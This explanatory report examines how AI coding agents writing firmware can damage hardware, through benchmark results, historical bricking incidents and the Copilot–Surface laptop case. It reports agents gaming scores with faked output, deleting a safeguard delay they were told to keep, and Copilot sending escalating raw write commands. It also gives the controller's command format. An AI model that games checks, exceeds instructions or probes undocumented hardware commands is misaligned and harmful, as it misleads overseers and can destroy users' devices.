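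The engineers' notes helped most on the hardest tasks, which combined several parts or used interrupts (signals that make the processor stop and deal with something urgent). On these tasks, correct first attempts rose from 20 of 42 to 39 of 42. However, before writing the notes, the engineers had seen the model's failed code for these same tasks, along with the errors and the boards' behaviour. The notes therefore partly addressed known mistakes, and would probably help less on a new task.

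The model failed two tasks even with engineers' notes and five attempts. In one, the instructions were not enough to determine which direction of a rotary knob counted as clockwise. In the other, a clock module designed for 5 volts made a 3.3-volt board unstable. No firmware could have fixed the voltage mismatch, but an agent that sees only code and console messages might keep rewriting the program.

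### Measurements from the device

Some requirements concern the hardware itself, such as how much current it draws or how hot it gets. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger et al., 2026) tested six models on three kinds of real microcontroller. The agents had to shrink neural networks to fit on a chip, reduce power use or keep a device cool while it still did its job. Each agent had up to ten attempts and received either a score alone, a score and the relevant documents, or a score, the documents, and measurements and messages from the board.

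| Task | Score only | With documents | With measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit an image-recognition network on the chip | 0% | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| Fit a speech network on a roomier chip | 16.7% | 19.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep peak current at or below 32 mA | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Reduce energy per cycle | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Stay at or below 37 °C in a normal room | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
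| Stay at or below 51 °C on a warm surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages count every attempt, including early ones that an agent later improved, so they are not comparable with EmbedGym's final pass rates. Without hardware feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every attempt at the image task, but GPT-5.4 at its higher reasoning setting succeeded in 40% of its attempts using documents alone. The claim in the paper's summary that leading models fail entirely without hardware feedback is therefore not true of the study as a whole.

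Adding measurements raised the average success rate on every task, but not every model improved. On the peak-current task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 90% of attempts with documents alone and 70% with both documents and measurements. This drop may be noise, since each figure is based on ten attempts.

Agents failed on details that the documents leave out. They mixed functions from two manufacturers' chips, and boards hung after a change of clock speed or never woke from sleep. Some agents improved their score by avoiding the work: they switched off the camera, fed the network invented data or printed a fixed message that the job was complete. The researchers used a second model to read the board's output and reject such attempts, then checked its decisions by hand.

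One failure locked a board until someone reset it by hand, which the agents could not do. On one of the chips, the MAX78000, firmware that enters deep sleep too soon after starting can lock out the debug probe, so the original firmware waited two seconds first. The researchers told the agents not to remove this delay, but agents deleted it to save power and locked the board. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it shows that an instruction in the prompt was not enough to protect the board.

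### Security flaws

Firmware can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to attack. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write networking and control code and ran it on an emulator. They sent the code random and malformed data, scanned its source for known mistakes, and recorded whether tasks finished on time.

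The agent-written firmware in the study had three main kinds of flaw. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. In a race condition, two tasks use the same data at once and leave it inconsistent. The third kind lets a flood of input keep the firmware so busy that it misses its deadlines.

The researchers then gave each error report back to GPT-4 to repair the flaw. Working alone, the model fixed 67.3% of the reported flaws. With three additional AI agents to look for threats, improve speed and check compliance, the repair rate rose to 92.4%. The longest time a critical task took also fell, from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds.

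These percentages are shares of the flaws that the tests detected, so they exclude any flaws the tests missed. Detection relied partly on searching the logs for words such as "overflow". The study also doesn't compare the code with firmware written by people. Its results are evidence that feedback helps a model repair known flaws, but not that the repaired firmware is 92% secure.

Models newer than GPT-4 have improved much more at writing code that works than at writing code that is secure. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 924 tasks in firmware and chip design. The task descriptions said what the code should do but did not mention security, and the benchmark then checked for protections that a careful engineer would add. The leading models of late 2025 met about 92% to 94% of the functional requirements on the first attempt, but only 37% to 43% of the security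 requirements. After up to five rounds of functional repairs, Gemini 3 Pro met 97.7% of the functional requirements and 46.1% of the security requirements.

In one example, a setting was supposed to lock after its first change. The model's code enforced the lock on the normal route but not on a second route that another part of the chip could use to write to the same register. The code still passed ordinary read and write tests. Even a general reminder about security improved the results notably, so the models can evidently write more secure code than they do unprompted. The published scores combine firmware with chip designs, and the researchers used a model to build the tasks, although experts checked a sample of 100.

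Other recent studies reach similar conclusions, but they are weaker evidence about firmware because they tested general software. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found vulnerabilities in code from all seven models it tested, and most of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) tested a repair loop on 5,000 programs in C, the language of most firmware. For CodeLlama 7B, a small and old model, the share of programs with detected flaws fell from 49% to 19%. The checker ignores programs that don't compile, so the 49% figure makes the original code look better than it was. Of the programs that did compile, 10.9% were free of detected flaws before the repairs and 73.4% were afterwards.

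### Which faults could harm hardware

All these benchmarks measure whether firmware behaves correctly, not whether it damages devices, so a 20% failure rate does not mean a 20% chance of breaking something. Whether a fault can do harm depends largely on what the firmware controls, and the last column of this table is inferred from that rather than measured.

| Fault | Example from the tests | Usual result | When it could harm hardware |
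|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong register or bit | Light sensor left in the wrong mode | A false reading | The register sets a voltage, a charging current or a fan |
| Reversed logic | A threshold or pin works the wrong way round | A lamp is off when it should be on | The pin switches a heater or motor |
| Timing | Firmware acts on a stale reading | A late or missing response | A pump or heater stays on |
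| Interrupts and shared data | Two tasks change the same value at once | Rare errors that are hard to reproduce | The lost signal was a limit switch or emergency stop |
| Start-up order | An agent removes the delay before deep sleep | A silent or locked board | Outputs switch on before the firmware has set safe values |
| Memory | Data overflows its buffer | A crash or restart | The crash leaves a motor running, or the overflow changes its command |

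EmbedGym gives some idea of how common the first two faults are. Agents failed 309 tasks with only a compiler but passed them after testing with the emulator. Of these failures, 33.0% involved reversed thresholds or pins, and another 27.2% involved faults in the code for an attached part, such as wrong register addresses, bits or scaling formulas. These percentages cover only faults that agents managed to fix, so they probably overstate the share of faults that are easy to expose by changing an input.

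Most of these faults would only have wasted time, because most of the tasks involve reading sensors, showing values or sending messages. Twenty-five of EmbedGym's 117 task descriptions are about motion or actuators (parts that move or switch things).

Firmware that passes its tests can still damage hardware. An emulated board has no parts to overheat, and firmware that draws too much current can pass a test that checks only the display. Embedded Arena comes closest to testing for this, because it records current and temperature on real boards. Zhang and colleagues warn that a brief peak in current can cause permanent damage even when the average is well within limits, so the measuring instrument has to be fast enough to record the peak.

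## How software commands can damage a device

A command that bricks a device usually leaves its electronics working but puts the wrong contents in one of its memory chips, and the device cannot start until someone restores the right ones. Other commands cause physical damage by wearing out a memory chip, overloading a pin or leaving a heater on.

### Overwritten boot code

A flash chip holds the boot firmware, and on many PCs the processor reaches this chip over SPI. To replace data in flash, software has to erase a block, which sets every bit to 1, and then write the new data, so the machine has no boot code between those two steps.

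*Upgrading BIOS using spi-intel*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a BIOS update on the MinnowBoard MAX, a small development board with an Intel processor. The user first copies the existing image from the chip to a file. The user then compares the checksums (short codes calculated from the contents) of the chip and the copy, and must stop if they differ. The next command erases the chip, and the user must not restart the board until the new image is in place.

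The board keeps running from working memory in the meantime. A power cut at that moment would leave the chip empty, and a faulty image can be just as bad. Repairing the board then requires an external programmer, a device that writes the chip directly. The backup helps only if the user has copied it to another computer, because the dead board can't read its own files.

### Writes that cannot be reversed

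Some bits in a chip, called fuses, can change only once. Chip makers use them to store calibration values, choose start-up options and lock the debug port, among other things. A wrong fuse setting survives every reset and reflash, so if it stops the device from working, the owner needs a new chip.

A chip's lock setting can also be stored in ordinary flash memory. In *Seemingly bricked Teensy LC with Rust*, a hobbyist describes flashing a program onto a small microcontroller board, which then stopped responding to the computer. The hobbyist thought a short circuit might have killed it and flashed a second board to check, but that board stopped responding too. The hobbyist then found a discussion of the chip's security setting and wondered whether the program had changed it.

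That is only a suspicion, but the mechanism is real. On this family of chips, one byte at a fixed address in flash controls security. Certain values block the debug probe and disable the full erase that would otherwise remove the lock. A program laid out slightly wrong in memory can put such a value there by accident. An agent might well repeat the hobbyist's experiment of trying a second board, because that is a sensible way to investigate most faults.

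### Worn-out flash

Each erase slightly damages a very thin insulating layer in the memory cells by forcing electric charge through it. Manufacturers therefore state how many cycles a memory should survive. The datasheet for the ATmega2560, a microcontroller on many hobbyist boards, lists 10,000 write/erase cycles for its program flash and 100,000 for its EEPROM, a separate small memory meant for settings.

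Suppose firmware on some chip saves a reading to flash every 30 seconds and erases the same page each time. If the flash has a 10,000-cycle rating, the page reaches it in:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

| Time between erases | Time to reach 10,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 days |
| 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |

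An agent would need more than a month to use up the rating by reflashing a board every five minutes, day and night, but a faulty loop in the firmware it wrote could do so within hours.

The rating is a minimum that the manufacturer promises under stated conditions, such as a range of temperatures. It applies to each page separately, so reflashing a whole chip uses one cycle on every page. Many pages last much longer than the rating, but the manufacturer doesn't promise that they will. A worn cell may still accept a value and return it correctly a second later, but lose it months afterwards, so reading the value back is a poor test for wear.

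Better firmware avoids most of the erasing. If each reading takes 8 bytes, a page of 4,096 bytes holds 512 readings. Firmware can write them one after another and erase the page only when it is full. At one reading every 30 seconds, the page then takes almost five years to reach its rated number of erases.

An agent that writes to a device's memory has to know the correct write limit. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI for Embedded Systems* (2026) includes sample instructions for an agent working on the ATmega2560, with a warning that flash writes wear the EEPROM and a limit of 100,000 cycles. The warning confuses the EEPROM with the flash memory that stores the program, and an agent that applied the limit to its own flashing could exceed the flash memory's rating tenfold.

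### Electrical damage

When software makes a pin an output, the chip connects that pin either to the supply voltage or to ground. If two chips drive the same wire in opposite directions, current flows through both of them with little to limit it. Suppose the supply is 3.3 volts and each output has an internal resistance of 30 ohms:

3.3 volts ÷ 60 ohms = 0.055 amps, or 55 milliamps

If the pins can safely carry 20 milliamps, they are now carrying nearly three times their limit. They may fail immediately or only weaken. One wrong bit can cause this, because a single bit often sets whether a pin is an input or an output.

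A wrong voltage can damage a device in a similar way. On some boards, software can set a power chip's output voltage over I2C. A value that suits one board may destroy a sensor on another before the program reads anything back.

In *How I Build Firmware with AI*, the pseudonymous engineer Errata Hunter warns that one misconfigured pin can cause enough current to damage nearby circuits. Errata Hunter, who writes firmware for Nordic chips with Claude Code, estimates that AI gets 10–15% of register addresses and bit values wrong, mostly by mixing up related chips. This is one person's impression rather than a count. If it is roughly right and the errors are independent, a set-up routine with 20 such values has an 88–96% chance of containing at least one error. Most of those errors would only stop something from working. To catch errors, Errata Hunter checks the critical parts of the AI's research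 against the datasheet before planning any code.

### Heat and motion

Heaters and motors can cause damage if they run too long. Firmware normally stops them at a temperature limit, at a switch that marks the end of travel, or after a set time. While debugging, an agent may remove a limit that keeps interrupting its tests. If a real fault was triggering the limit, the heater or motor will then keep running. Agents in the Embedded Arena tests similarly deleted a protective delay to save power.

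A crash can also leave a heater on. A thermal fuse wired into the heater's supply still works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the firmware.

### Bus scans that corrupted ThinkPads

Many devices keep settings, serial numbers and calibration data in memory separate from their boot code. The boot firmware may fail to start if this data is missing or inconsistent, even though the data looks less critical than the code. Programs were damaging this memory long before anyone used coding agents.

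*/usr/sbin/sensors-detect corrupts firmware* (Roszkowski, August 2001) reported that an IBM ThinkPad 570 would no longer boot after a Linux program from the lm_sensors project searched it for temperature sensors. The program found chips by sending a very short message to each address on the I2C bus and noting which ones answered. Under the rules of I2C, this message contains no data and should change nothing.

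One chip in some ThinkPads, the Atmel 24RF08, did not follow those rules. According to lm_sensors' *README.thinkpad*, the scan corrupted its contents, presumably because of a flaw in the chip's internal logic. At the next start, the BIOS found that the checksum didn't match and stopped. The screen usually showed an EEPROM checksum error, according to ThinkWiki's *Problem with lm-sensors*.

The developers released their main fixes in September 2002. The scan now reads a byte from the addresses where such memories normally are, instead of sending the short message. The bus driver also checks the computer's manufacturer and quits if it is IBM. The developers considered keeping a list of safe or unsafe models, but decided against it because it would need constant updating. Even after the fixes, they advised ThinkPad owners not to install the program. It was of little use to them anyway, because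 on most ThinkPads the sensors belong to the embedded controller, which is on a different connection. The scan had put those machines at risk without being able to find their sensors.

### A debugging tool that erased network cards

In 2008, people testing Linux 2.6.27 found that their network hardware had stopped working, and in some cases it still didn't work after they went back to an older system. Chris Jones, in *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk*, reported that the new kernel could corrupt the memory where some Intel network chips store data such as their network address. The suspected cause was the chips' driver, e1000e, but an Ubuntu developer pointed out that the previous kernel contained the same driver.

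The cause was ftrace, a tool that records which functions the kernel runs. Brandeburg (2008), an Intel engineer, gave the sequence in the same bug report:

1. A driver loads, and ftrace notes the address of some of its start-up code.
2. The driver discards that code, which frees the address for other uses.
3. The e1000e driver loads, and the kernel assigns the freed address to the registers that control the network chip's memory.
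4. ftrace goes back to the address to modify the code it noted earlier, and writes to the registers instead.
5. Depending on what it writes, the network chip corrupts a few bytes or erases a whole block.

ftrace did have a safety check. It used an instruction that changes a location only if the location still holds the expected value. As Rostedt (2008), in *[PATCH -stable] disable CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE due to possible memory corruption on module unload*, explained, that instruction is reliable on ordinary memory but has undefined results on device registers, where it will probably write something anyway.

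Intel protected the hardware before anyone found the cause. A patch by Brandeburg and Allan (2008), in *[PATCH] e1000e* made the chip ignore all writes and erases to its settings until the user switched the machine fully off and on. Two weeks later, Rostedt's patch disabled the faulty part of ftrace, and the next kernel version had a safer design.

Brandeburg concluded that the driver had never been at fault. Rostedt accepted the blame for ftrace but insisted that the driver also had a bug, because a driver should never leave a card in a state where one random write can brick it. The driver bug is more relevant to agents. An agent's wrong guess could also disable such a device, and fixing ftrace did not remove that risk.

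Recovery depended on preparation, so Brandeburg urged testers to save a copy of the chip's memory with a single command, which Intel could then help them write back. Intel's *[PATCH 2.6.27-rc8 0/1] e1000e nvm fix* promised tools to restore the memory from a saved copy or from an identical computer. Seifried (2009), in *Security Lessons Ftrace*, wrote that by January 2009 Intel had reportedly supplied images for repairing broken cards. Owners without an image could try a BIOS update or replace the hardware. Jones also warned against using one of Intel's own utilities, which worsened the damage until the computer could no longer detect the network chip.

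### Deleted UEFI variables

UEFI firmware keeps settings in named variables, and Linux presents each variable as a file, so an administrator can delete one with the ordinary command for deleting files. The Next Web (2016) reported that an MSI laptop would not power on after a command to delete everything on the system also removed these files.

Peter Jones explains in *efi*, a change to the Linux kernel, that some manufacturers' firmware used UEFI variables to store data it needed at start-up and could not recreate. This is more exact than The Next Web's description of the firmware itself as missing. Jones called these cases firmware bugs because the UEFI specification does not require such variables. He still changed Linux, because people already had the laptops. Linux now marks all UEFI variables as unchangeable, except for a list of standard ones.

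*Bricking systems using rm* (flussence, mjg59 and gregkh, 2016), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, covers why Linux had presented the variables as files. The developer Matthew Garrett, posting as mjg59, replied that the older interface could not handle large variables and that nobody then had reason to expect such fragile firmware. One warning had come in 2013, when The Register reported that some Samsung laptops could fail to start once their variable storage was more than half full. Linux could fill that storage by saving a crash record, and Garrett showed that a Windows program could disable the laptops as well.

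The kernel's protection only prevents accidents. The Linux kernel documentation page *efivarfs* notes that an administrator can still remove the protective mark with one command. A person who sees the resulting error will probably stop and wonder why the file is protected, but an agent working through a list of files to delete may know the command and use it to get past the error.

### One extra byte in Ubuntu 17.10

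In late 2017, owners of Lenovo laptops could no longer save BIOS settings after installing version 17.10 of Ubuntu, a form of Linux. Some also could not start from a USB drive. *Ubuntu 17.10 corrupting BIOS* (2017), a report on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, lists 17 models from Lenovo, two from Acer and one from Toshiba. In extreme cases, the laptop did not start at all, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Lenovo BIOS corrupted by Ubuntu 17.10* (2018).

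The fault was an arithmetic error in the driver for the flash chip that holds the BIOS. The driver must give the hardware the number of bytes to send, minus one. To send one byte, it should have written 0, but it wrote 1, so the hardware sent two. When the driver set the chip's first status register, the extra byte could end up in the second. In *anyone know what happened here?* (Stojsavljevic, 2017), a discussion among developers of open-source boot firmware, Matt DeVillier explains that this could set a bit that swaps the protected and unprotected parts of the chip. The area where the BIOS saves its settings became read-only.

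Meng (2017), in *[PATCH 03/10] spi-nor*, had published the correction on 1 September. Seven weeks later, the owner whose machine details appear in the bug report installed Ubuntu 17.10, whose kernel did not yet include it. Ubuntu's developers removed the download in December, disabled the driver, and offered the release again from 11 January 2018.

Disabling the driver protected other laptops but did not repair the affected ones, because the bit stays set even when the power is off. Installing a kernel with the corrected driver cleared the bit on many machines. On the rest, the command failed because the chip accepts permanent changes only after a particular "write enable" code, and the driver was sending a similar code that permits only temporary ones. A further patch, described on Launchpad, made the driver send the right code.

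A few laptops had a different fault with much the same symptom. *[PATCH] mfd* (2017) explains that the BIOS on the ThinkPad Yoga checks at each start whether software has switched off a write-protection bit and, if so, resets all settings to their defaults. The fix here was for Linux to leave the bit alone. A follow-up report on Launchpad notes that this fault does no lasting damage but returns if the owner starts an older kernel.

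### What recovery takes

The table grades damage by the least that will repair it.

| Recovery needs | Who can usually do it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reset, or switching off completely | The owner | A hung board; a wrong value in a register that clears without power |
| A reflash or other corrective write by software | An owner with the right file and instructions | Faulty firmware on a development board; the Ubuntu 17.10 lock, on laptops that still started; an e1000e network chip with a saved copy |
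| An external programmer | A repairer who can open the case and reach the chip | Overwritten boot code; probably deleted UEFI variables |
| A new part | A repairer or the manufacturer | A wrongly set fuse; worn-out flash; a burnt pin; a ThinkPad's settings chip, if nobody can rewrite it |

The grade of the same damage can vary with the circumstances. Damage that needs only a reflash on a board with a debug probe attached would need a repairer on a sealed product. Without a backup, a corrupted network chip can require a new main board, which one Ubuntu tester in 2008 priced at over $500 for a laptop. A hurried repair can also make the damage worse, as Intel's utility did. An agent that has damaged a device should probably save what is left on the chip before trying anything else.

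### What an agent changes

All of these mechanisms can occur without an AI, and an agent mainly makes them easier to trigger, partly because it tries more things per hour. Vaughan describes a setup in which Codex repeats the whole cycle without a person, with the usual restrictions on file and device access switched off. In one project, Codex found a fault in a device's communication settings by repeatedly loading diagnostic versions of the firmware onto the hardware.

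Small risks add up at that pace. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing lasting damage, an engineer who makes 20 attempts in a day has about a 2% chance of causing such damage. An agent that makes an attempt every two minutes around the clock makes 720 in a day, which raises the chance to about 51%. The true chance per attempt is unknown and depends heavily on the device, but the agent's daily risk will be much higher than the engineer's wherever the chance per attempt is small and the agent doesn't learn which commands to avoid.

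Agents may also be more willing than engineers to send commands that no public document describes. An engineer who finds an unknown register on an expensive laptop has a reason to leave it alone, but an agent with a task to finish may simply try values. The Surface laptop's controller failed after an agent sent it raw, undocumented commands. The ThinkPad scans show that even a careful search carries risk, because the people who wrote that program chose a message that the I2C standard defines as harmless.

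The hardest problem for an agent is that damage can appear after a command has finished. The ThinkPads ran normally until their next start, and the damage to the network chips appeared when the driver next loaded. Success messages don't help much. In Downtown Doug Brown's *fixing an emachines el1200 bios bug with claude* (2026), the flashing program reported that it had verified a BIOS image made by Claude, but after the restart the PC showed nothing on its screen. The program had checked only that the chip matched the file, and the file was faulty. An agent that stops when it sees "verified" will report success even if the machine can no longer start.

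Requiring a restart before the agent reports success would expose such faults, and this is a good rule on a development board with a debug probe. On a PC that cannot recover from a failed boot, however, restarting after a bad write also removes the owner's easy repair. Until the restart, the running system can often write the old image back, as the MinnowBoard's user can after erasing its flash. The agent therefore needs a tested backup and a working way to restore it before it writes anything. If it suspects a bad write, it should restore the old contents before it restarts.

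## How an agent disabled a laptop while trying to dim its screen

Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, asked Microsoft's Copilot to adjust the screen backlight on a Surface laptop. Copilot sent commands to the laptop's embedded controller, and the machine no longer worked after the next restart. Claburn reported the case in The Register on 12 June 2026. Microsoft had by then spent 90 days quietly issuing repairs.

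According to Darcy, Copilot wrote and ran four Python scripts on its own, each more aggressive than the last, to find the values that control the backlight. The scripts sent raw commands directly to the controller, which Microsoft calls the Surface Aggregator Module, or SAM. One script caused the damage by blindly sending the numbered commands in one category, one after another. It included no data with them, so those that were write commands stored garbage.

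Until the restart, the laptop ran from the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory. The controller then tried to load its corrupt stored firmware, and the laptop could not complete its power-on self-test, the check it runs before starting anything else. Darcy says the owner of such a machine cannot start it from USB, reset it to factory settings or reach the BIOS menu, and may have to pay hundreds of dollars for a new motherboard.

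### Checking one detail

Darcy is the only source for what Copilot did, but one part of the account is easy to check. Darcy gave the number that the scripts used to reach the controller, 0xC028A501. Linux programs use numbers like this to tell a driver which operation to perform. The number also encodes the size of the accompanying data, here 0x28, or 40 bytes.

The definition in Luz's *Surface System Aggregator Module (SSAM) user-space EC interface* produces exactly this number. Its request structure has 8 bytes of addresses and status, 16 bytes describing the data to send and 16 describing the reply, or 40 bytes in total. The scripts therefore used a real Linux interface, and the laptop was probably running Linux, although Claburn does not name the operating system. The number is the same for every command to the controller, harmless or not, so it doesn't help to identify which command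 did the damage.

*User-Space EC Interface (cdev)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that users must load this interface by hand and should use it only for development and debugging. Either Darcy had loaded it earlier or Copilot loaded it during the task.

Searching for unknown commands is not in itself a misuse of the interface. Luz (2020), who added it to Linux, listed reverse-engineering among its main purposes in *platform/surface*. But there are safer ways to begin. For example, Luz took the names of the controller's command categories from text inside the Windows driver, which doesn't require sending anything to the device.

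### The format of a command

Microsoft has not published the controller's command format, so Linux developers reverse-engineered it. Linux kernel documentation's *Surface Serial Hub Protocol* warns that its description may therefore be wrong or incomplete. Each command has an eight-byte header, followed by any data it needs. The header below is for a command that reads the first temperature sensor.

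| Field | Size | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 1 byte | 0x80 | This is a command |
| Target category | 1 byte | 0x03 | Temperature and cooling |
| Target ID | 1 byte | 0x01 | Send to the main controller |
| Source ID | 1 byte | 0x00 | Sent by the PC |
| Instance ID | 1 byte | 0x01 | The first sensor |
| Request ID | 2 bytes | A running number | Matches the reply to the request |
| Command ID | 1 byte | 0x01 | Read the temperature |

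The category and the command ID together determine what the controller does. Command 1 means "read the temperature" in category 3 and something else in every other category. No field marks a command as a read or a write, so the sender has to know which it is.

The amount of data sent with a command doesn't show whether the command only reads, either. Reading a temperature requires no data, but for some other reads, such as reading a setting from a keyboard or touchpad, the PC must first send a byte that identifies the setting.

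The messages do carry checksums, but these only show whether the bytes arrived intact.

### Why there was no safe range to scan

Darcy suggests numbering read commands from 0x01 to 0x0F and write commands from 0x10 to 0x1F, so that a scanning script could avoid the writes with a single rule to stay below 0x10. On the Surface controller, reads and writes share the same range.

The Linux drivers confirm this for two categories. Hrastnik and Luz list four commands for keyboards, touchpads and other input devices in *surface_hid.c*. Debian's copy of another Linux driver, *surface_platform_profile.c*, contains two of the commands for temperature and cooling.

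| Command ID | Temperature and cooling (category 0x03) | Input devices (category 0x15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a temperature | **Writes** an output report |
| 2 | Reads the performance profile | Reads a feature report |
| 3 | **Writes** the performance profile | **Writes** a feature report |
| 4 | No command in these two sources | Reads a device's description |

An output report is a message to an input device, such as one that turns on the Caps Lock light. A feature report holds settings. Darcy says Copilot's script called both write commands in the right-hand column with empty data.

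Darcy also says that nobody can safely scan even two consecutive numbers. That is true of the four input-device commands, where every second one is a write, but temperature commands 1 and 2 are both reads. Scanning is still no safer, because an agent can't know which pattern an unfamiliar category follows. If it had learned from the temperature category that command 1 is harmless, it would start with command 1 in the input category, which is a write.

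The two commands can differ by only one byte. Changing the category byte in the temperature request from 0x03 to 0x15 turns it into an output report with no data, which is one of the calls Darcy describes. The controller may still reject it, since some commands work only with particular target and instance IDs, but the format offers no other protection.

Sending no data works as a precaution only if the controller checks the length of what it receives. The theory is that a read will return its value and a write will have nothing to store. The Linux driver always puts at least one byte in an output or feature report, to identify the report. Firmware that expects this byte but doesn't check for it may use whatever an earlier message left in the same place in memory. This would explain how empty messages wrote garbage, though neither Darcy nor Microsoft has confirmed this.

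### What the scripts could learn from the replies

Trial and error was a poor method here because most errors weren't visible. Some of the controller's commands produce no reply, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, the category and command ID don't show which ones. When a script sends an unknown command and gets no reply, the command could have been invalid, or it could have been a write that succeeded.

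A program can make Linux wait for a reply. Otherwise, Linux reports the request as complete once it has sent the message, whatever the controller does next. The controller acknowledges most messages, but the acknowledgment only confirms delivery. When Linux developers sent the controller five commands at once, it acknowledged all five but carried out only four.

The screen's brightness would have been the most useful evidence, but it may never have changed. Luz's *Surface Serial Hub (SSH) protocol and communication interface* lists 38 known command categories but describes only nine. One of the others, 0x17, is abbreviated BKL, which could stand for the backlight of the screen or of the keyboard. The two write commands that Darcy names are in category 0x15, for input devices. If the scripts mainly tried commands in that category, it was probably the wrong one.

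It's also possible that no command to this controller sets the screen's brightness, since the graphics chip does that on some laptops. In that case, every attempt leaves the screen unchanged and the laptop still working, and Copilot responded to such results by trying harder.

### The odds of a lucky scan

A made-up example shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose a category has 32 commands, 4 of them destructive, and an agent tries 10 different ones at random. The first has a 28 in 32 chance of being safe. If it is, 27 safe commands remain among 31, and so on down to 19 among 23 for the tenth:

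P(no damage) = 28/32 × 27/31 × … × 19/23 = C(28, 10) ÷ C(32, 10) ≈ 0.20

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The agent has about an 80% chance of running at least one of the four destructive commands.

| Different commands tried | Chance of avoiding all four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.4% |
| 32 | 0% |

The numbers 32 and 4 are invented, because the public documentation does not list how many of the controller's commands are destructive. If only one of the 32 were destructive, the agent would get through 10 attempts safely about 69% of the time, but a scan of the whole category would still reach that command.

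A run of harmless attempts should not reassure the agent, although in ordinary debugging it would be a reason to continue. In the example, four of the 32 commands are destructive, so the chance of hitting one on the first attempt is 12.5%. After 10 safe commands, the same four are among the 22 that remain, and the chance on the next attempt is 18%.

Copilot's script went through the commands systematically, so the result depended on where the destructive commands were in the sequence and how far the script got. The damage did not stop the script early, because the laptop kept running.

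The Linux drivers are a better source of commands than scanning, because they name the commands their developers have identified and show which ones read and which ones write. Copilot could have searched the driver code for a brightness command and, if it found none, told Darcy so.

### Two accounts of the failure

Microsoft accepts that the flaw was real and thanks Darcy and The Register for reporting it. But its statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked*, describes a different and milder problem.

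| | Darcy | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The controller accepts any write, without a check | A deprecated UEFI interface, meaning one that Microsoft has retired but not removed |
| Result | Permanent failure | A boot loop, in which the machine keeps restarting |
| Devices | Apparently Surface Laptops 3 to 6 and Surface Books 1 to 3; not Surface Go; Arm models untested | "Some devices" |
| Conditions | Secure Boot and Secure Core off | Administrator rights, and Secure Boot off |

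Secure Boot allows only approved software to start the machine, and Secure Core is Microsoft's name for a wider set of protections.

The two accounts may describe the same event. The boot firmware depends on the controller, so a controller that fails to start could well send the PC into a loop. The list of command categories also includes FWU and UFI, which might stand for "firmware update" and "UEFI". If one of the scripts reached either category, a command to the controller could have affected the boot firmware too. Both meanings are guesses, and Darcy's description of the scan mentions only one category.

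Claburn's article gives two different accounts of what the scripts overwrote. In one place it says they overwrote the embedded controller's firmware, and in another that they triggered an update command that overwrote the UEFI and Secure Boot firmware. These are separate pieces of software, and a repairer would need to know which one to restore. Someone could find out by reading the laptop's memory chips with an external programmer and comparing the contents with those of a working machine. Neither Darcy nor Microsoft offers such a comparison.

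The same test would help determine whether the damage was permanent. Darcy's laptop was bricked in the usual sense, but "permanently bricked" can also mean that no one can repair the board. That is a stronger claim, because an external programmer can often restore overwritten flash. A laptop in what Microsoft calls a "boot loop" is just as unusable if its owner cannot interrupt the loop, though the phrase sounds less serious.

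The two accounts also don't identify which command disabled the laptop. According to the headline, a single packet could brick a device, but Copilot's scripts sent many.

### How many devices were affected

Neither account gives the number of affected laptops. Darcy told Claburn that complaints about Surface laptops failing to start had been common on support forums for years, but Claburn could not link any of them to this flaw. Laptops fail to start for many reasons, and most owners have never sent a raw command to an embedded controller.

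Parts of Darcy's list of models are also doubtful. According to the Linux Kernel Driver DataBase's *CONFIG_SURFACE_AGGREGATOR*, Surface devices from the fifth generation onwards have the controller, including the Surface Pro 5 and Surface Book 2, but the Surface Go does not. That supports Darcy's exception for the Go. It also suggests that the list should include Surface Pro tablets and omit the first Surface Book, which is older, or at least that the first Surface Book would need a different method of access. Having the controller does not prove that a device has the flaw, since firmware differs between models.

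Microsoft says it has released updates for "most impacted devices", which implies that some affected models had none in June. Far fewer people are probably at risk than there are machines with the flaw. According to Slashdot's summary, employer-managed devices are not at risk, and the remaining risk is to people without the update who use Linux, or who use Windows and have turned off the protections for gaming, installed custom drivers or enabled booting from USB.

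### An accident without an attacker

Microsoft told Claburn that there was "no realistic attack scenario". An attacker would need administrator rights and a machine with Secure Boot already off, and someone with that much access could do plenty of other harm. This is a reasonable assessment of deliberate attacks, since few criminals would go to such trouble to break a laptop they already control.

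It has little bearing on accidents, because an owner can meet all of those conditions without an attacker. A Linux user may switch Secure Boot off to install an unapproved driver, and may then give a coding agent administrator rights to avoid typing passwords. Before agents, the people most likely to send raw commands to this controller were a small group of developers who had some idea of the danger. An agent can now send those commands for someone who only wants a dimmer screen and has never heard of the controller.

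### Would removing one cause have been enough?

The damage had at least four causes: the agent guessed at commands, it had permission to run them, the laptop's protection was off, and the controller accepted them. The table shows what would probably have happened if only one of these had been different. Its entries are judgements, since no one has published a test that repeats the accident with each cause removed.

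| Change | Would it have prevented the damage? |
|---|---|
| The agent uses only commands it can identify | Yes |
| The agent cannot get administrator rights | Almost certainly |
| A person must approve each script | Only if that person recognises the danger |
| Secure Boot stays on | Yes, if Microsoft is right |
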